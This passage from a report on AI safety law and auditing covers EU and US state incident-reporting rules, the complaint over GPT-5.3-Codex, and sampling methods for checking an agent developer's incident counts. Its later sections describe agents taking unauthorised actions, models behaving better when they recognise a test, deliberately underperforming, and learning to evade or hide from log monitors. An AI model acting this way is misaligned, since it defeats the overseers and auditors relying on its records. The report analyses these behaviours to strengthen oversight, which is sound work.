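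Where neither exception applies, the EU has the shortest wait for an outside check, because evaluators test the model before release. But unlike the auditors who report each year under the Digital Services Act, they do not issue a conclusion on whether the company complied with the law.

For incidents, the Code has four deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

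| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

This is the closest any of these laws comes to a severity scale, but it only sets how quickly an incident must be reported, not how much it counts. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a data breach, presumably because a breach can spread while officials wait. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died, the first report would be due within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, ten days in the EU and 15 days in California.

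Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, either when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

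These powers come closer to a bank supervisor's than anything in the state laws does. However, the Commission is not required to use them, so a model could stay on sale for years without the Commission testing it.

### Whose standard the developer has to meet

The state laws specify which subjects a framework must cover but not how strict it must be. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which the law then requires it to follow. Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them.

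Suppose two developers test their models on the same set of hacking tasks, and both models complete 40%. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards at 20%, while Developer B's requires them at 60%. If both release their models without the safeguards, only A violates a law requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a law gives companies a reason to promise less.

A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare the two versions. But A could raise its threshold to 50% on 1 May, release the model on 5 May and publish the change on 31 May. The attorney general might call that misleading, especially if the transparency report did not mention the change. The state laws set no minimum threshold that would prevent it.

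The Illinois auditor will also mostly check whether a developer complied with its own framework, because the section under audit requires that. An auditor can object that a framework omits a required subject, but has no clear basis for objecting that a threshold is too high.

The EU's rules are partly different. The AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code names four that every signatory must examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories still define their own levels of acceptable risk, but the Commission can decide that those levels are too lenient and order a company to do more. No state official can do this under the three state laws.

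### The first alleged breach

The best-known accusation under SB 53 so far concerns what a developer's own framework requires. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company had not put them in place.

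OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had both High cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that second ability.

OpenAI's reading of its policy may be the intended one, but a company that writes an ambiguous rule shouldn't get to choose what the rule means after a release. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI could in principle be liable even if it had misread its policy honestly. Only the attorney general can ask a court to impose the penalty, so the Midas Project could publish its complaint but could not sue for the penalty.

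An Illinois-style audit would have helped here because the auditor could have read the internal test results and recorded whether the missing safeguards were a material deviation. The auditor would still have had to interpret the framework, and would probably have relied heavily on the developer's explanation.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may test OpenAI's claims before any audit does. The state is relying on its business-practices law, which doesn't depend on the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If the case goes ahead, the state can seek OpenAI's internal records, including those behind the 80 losses of control.

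## How a safety figure can be reported and tested

An auditor hired under the Illinois act will have to decide how to test a developer's safety figures, because the act prescribes neither the tests nor a format for the figures. Existing voluntary standards can help with both the tests and the format. They cover how companies describe their safety practices, how they report tests for dangerous knowledge, and how much confidence an audit should give, but not how to count the harmful things a model has done or how to check that count.

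### The OECD's questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. The framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. In the first round, which opened in February 2025, organisations answered 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD published the answers.

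*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 submissions of 9 to 60 pages. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen submissions covered the whole organisation, one covered specific models and ten covered a mixture, which made them difficult to compare. Many questions were only about whether an organisation did something, so organisations could answer with a vague yes.

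According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information, but somebody else would probably have to discover the error first.

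Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures and details of any independent audit, including who did it and what they found. Version 2.0 came out in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had pledged to use it. The OECD's (2026) list of changes includes separate questions for developers and users of models and a link to a catalogue of metrics, but it does not mention required figures or audit details.

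### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a much more demanding standard for capability figures from question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer's report on a new model earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. The criteria include the exact model version, the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty in the score, and how well human experts do on the same test.

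All the details have to be in one document so that readers don't have to search for them. A company may leave out dangerous information if it shares that information with an independent body and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed at the time. Seven of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarised were not met, even partly, by any of the reports. No report gave an example question or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

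One of their examples shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

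STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company could earn all 28 points by fully describing a poor test of a dangerous model. Many of the criteria, such as whether human graders agreed and whether the company set its thresholds before it saw the results, would also suit a harm figure. But an incident figure would need a denominator and an estimate of recall as well.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

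Accountants have long had to say how far readers can rely on their checks. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) uses two levels of assurance. Its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that reasonable assurance gives high but not absolute confidence, while limited assurance gives less because the auditor does less work.

Auditors giving limited assurance typically say that they found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong, while those giving reasonable assurance say that it is correct in all material respects. To give limited assurance on the invented developer's 510 incidents, an auditor might interview the staff who compiled the list, compare the monthly totals and read a few logs. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would need to test proper samples and search for incidents missing from the list.

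At either level, the company must have used suitable criteria to prepare the information, and the auditor must expect to be able to get the evidence. For example, an auditor could not properly accept a job to confirm that "harm fell by 40%" if nobody had defined harm.

### The four AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea to AI companies, with two more levels at the top. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

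| Level | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system through its programming interface, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
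| 3, high | All models, training data and safety decisions, over several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Checking an incident count requires at least level 2, because the auditor needs logs.

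Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some other industries would not call level 1 an audit.

Cost is a weak objection to requiring level 2 of the largest companies, but it is a good reason not to require it of everyone. A cost of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million, the threshold for most of California's duties, but 10% for a start-up with $10 million.

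Feasibility is a bigger problem. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and evaluators standardised their methods. In November OpenAI still said that no standards existed for embedded evaluations. Some evaluators do follow common principles. SecureBio, for example, uses the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard to keep its assessments independent and transparent. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment soon. Level 3 also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditors, and neither the White House Accord nor the Illinois act provides for this.

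### A one-page disclosure

A company can report a figure responsibly before an audit by publishing it on one page with the facts readers need to interpret it. Here is such a page for the invented developer, with some new details to fill the gaps.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw figure | 510 incidents, down from 1,000 the year before |
| Definition | An agent does something that neither the user nor the developer authorised, whether or not it causes harm |
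| Unit | One task with at least one such action |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December, by date of the action |
| Denominator | 680,000 tasks with stored logs, up from 340,000 |
| Detection method | An automated monitor flags logs and staff confirm each flag |
| Estimated recall | 80%, from a test in year one; no newer test |
| Exclusions | Internal testing; 120,000 tasks for customers who do not allow stored logs |
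| Changes since the last report | Same definition and monitor; the agents have been able to send email since June |
| Weighting status | Weights of 1, 5 and 25, published before year one; not yet applied |
| Audit status | Unaudited; the auditor reports in April |
| May readers compare it with the 40% target? | No. The weighting and audit are incomplete, and the commitment does not specify total harm or harm per task |

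The developer can still announce that incidents fell by 49%, but a careful reader will have reasons to doubt the figure. The recall estimate is a year old, and the agents have since gained a new way to cause incidents, which the monitor may not recognise. The count also excludes internal testing, so it would miss an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

The definition of an incident needs particular care, because a company that counts only actual harm will report far fewer incidents than one that also counts near misses, even if their agents behave identically. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm, which includes near misses.

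A company could lie on the form, but each entry is a specific claim, which an auditor can test more easily than a press release about safer agents.

### The auditor's tests

The auditor can begin by tracing the listed incidents to the logs to confirm that each happened in the right period and is listed only once. With 510 incidents, it could trace them all. This test finds false entries, which mattered most in the mortgage settlement because the banks wanted a high total. A developer that has promised to reduce harm wants a low total, so the auditor should put more effort into finding incidents missing from the list.

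Next, reviewers who cannot see the developer's severity ratings re-rate a random sample. The auditor mixes in some harmless logs so that the reviewers don't assume every log shows an incident. Even a few wrong ratings can noticeably change the weighted total. If four of the 400 minor incidents were really serious, the total would rise by 96 (4 × 24), or about 7%, but the count would stay at 510.

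The auditor checks for changed definitions by applying both years' rules to the same cases. Suppose the developer stopped counting actions that an agent reversed by itself, and 150 of the 1,000 incidents in year one were of this kind. Under the new rule, year one would have had 850 incidents, and the fall to 510 in year two would be 40% rather than 49%.

The auditor also reruns the calculation from the incident list, using the developer's published weights. This is quick and can catch arithmetic errors, but it would not have caught any of the problems above.

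### How many records to check

For a company with tens of thousands of incidents, the auditor would trace a random sample. Suppose it checks 300 and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. One error in the sample would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and three errors would raise it to about 2.6%.

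An upper bound of 1% is reassuring when it applies to the incidents on the list, but it is almost useless for finding out how many are missing. If the auditor read 300 of the developer's roughly 680,000 unflagged logs and found no incidents, up to 1% of the unflagged logs could still contain one. That would be about 6,800 missed incidents, 13 times the number the developer reported.

In the example, the monitor caught 510 of 850 true incidents and missed 340, which is 0.05% of the unflagged logs. The number of missed incidents an auditor can expect to find is

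sample size × share of missed cases = 60,000 × 0.0005 = 30

Reading 60,000 logs of a chatbot's messages at two minutes each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

An auditor who finds 30 cases can estimate recall at 60%, with a 95% range of about 51% to 69%. After correction for recall, weighted harm in year two would be between 1,960 and 2,630, compared with 2,000 in year one. Even if the auditor knew year one's recall exactly, it could not be sure whether harm rose or fell. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many logs.

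The auditor would also learn very little from the sample about the most serious incidents. If the monitor missed these at the same rate as other incidents, it missed about 13, and the auditor would expect to find only about one of them, with about a 30% chance of finding none.

There are cheaper methods, but each needs an assumption that may be wrong:

- **Customer reports.** If customers reported 100 incidents and the monitor had caught 60 of them, its recall would be about 60%. But customers mostly notice blatant incidents, which the monitor probably also catches more easily, so this estimate is likely to be too high.
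- **A second model that ranks the unflagged logs by risk.** If the riskiest tenth contained 80% of the missed incidents, the auditor would need to read only about 7,500 logs from that tenth to find 30. But if it then read 7,500 of the remaining logs and found nothing, those could still hide up to 245 incidents.
- **Planted cases.** The auditor adds 100 simulated serious incidents to the logs and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 60, recall for such cases is between about 50% and 70%. Simulated incidents may be easier to detect than real ones, though, and nobody can simulate a kind of incident they have not thought of.

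An auditor could use all three and investigate if the results disagreed.

### Private logs

Agents' logs can contain customers' emails, code and business plans, so a developer may have good reason not to let outsiders read 60,000 logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or devices, or in a secure computing environment where they can run tests without taking the data away. By January 2026, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute had tried such an environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

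The company could also remove names and other personal details first. That works for checking whether an agent deleted a file, but less well for checking whether it sent someone's medical history to their employer, because the message may look harmless without the names and job titles.

No privacy-protecting method would let the auditor examine the 120,000 tasks that have no stored logs. The auditor could survey the customers involved, but otherwise it would have to say that its conclusion does not cover those tasks.

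### Models that recognise a test

As a warning to the AI industry, McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected an emissions test. An AI model can learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it.

To check whether an agent behaves more safely when it can tell it is being tested, an auditor could replay risky tasks from the logs in two versions, one unchanged and one with obvious signs of a test added. If the agent exceeded its instructions in 3% of the unchanged tasks but only 1% of the marked ones, the developer's own test results would probably be too favourable. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 800 tasks in each version.

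Even if the two rates were equal, the auditor could not conclude that the model behaves the same way in real use. The model might have recognised both versions as tests, because the websites and colleagues it dealt with were simulated. At level 2, auditors would also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but the methods for doing this are still new.

Counts from real use avoid much of this problem, although an agent might still hide its actions if it knows a monitor reads its logs.

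### Measures that become targets

A developer that has promised fewer incidents can report fewer by making its agents safer or by making incidents harder to detect. It may do the second by accident, because agents trained not to set off the monitor may learn to do the same things in ways the monitor misses. The incident count and the monitor's recall would then fall together.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose some of their own measures and run tests where the company cannot watch, so that the company can't prepare its model for them. An auditor could run a hidden test alongside the public count. If the count improved but the hidden result did not, the developer probably improved the figure more than the agents' behaviour.

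A hidden test does not stay hidden for long once auditors discuss its results with the company. The auditor could replace it every year, but that makes trends harder to see. Running the old and new tests together for a year would let the auditor compare them, though this means doing the work twice.

### Weights chosen after the results

If a developer sets its severity weights after counting the incidents, an auditor cannot tell whether it chose them in order to pass. A developer that does not want to publish its weights before the year begins can give a dated copy to someone independent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings together published AI test results, plans to link to a system for registering evaluation plans in advance once such a system is running.

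Fixed weights can't cover a kind of harm that nobody expected. A developer that needs to revise them could publish its totals under both the old and new weights for at least a year.

If it is too late to fix the weights in advance, an auditor can report which weights would make the developer pass. Let a minor incident count as 1, a moderate one as *m* and a serious one as *s*. Before any correction for recall, the developer achieves a 40% cut only if

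400 + 90*m* + 20*s* ≤ 0.6 × (900 + 90*m* + 10*s*)

which simplifies to 36*m* + 14*s* ≤ 140. If a moderate incident counts at least as much as a minor one, *s* cannot be more than about 7.4. Anyone who thinks a serious incident is at least ten times as bad as a minor one can therefore conclude that the developer missed its target, without choosing an exact weight. With 20 types of incident instead of three, the result would be much harder to summarise.
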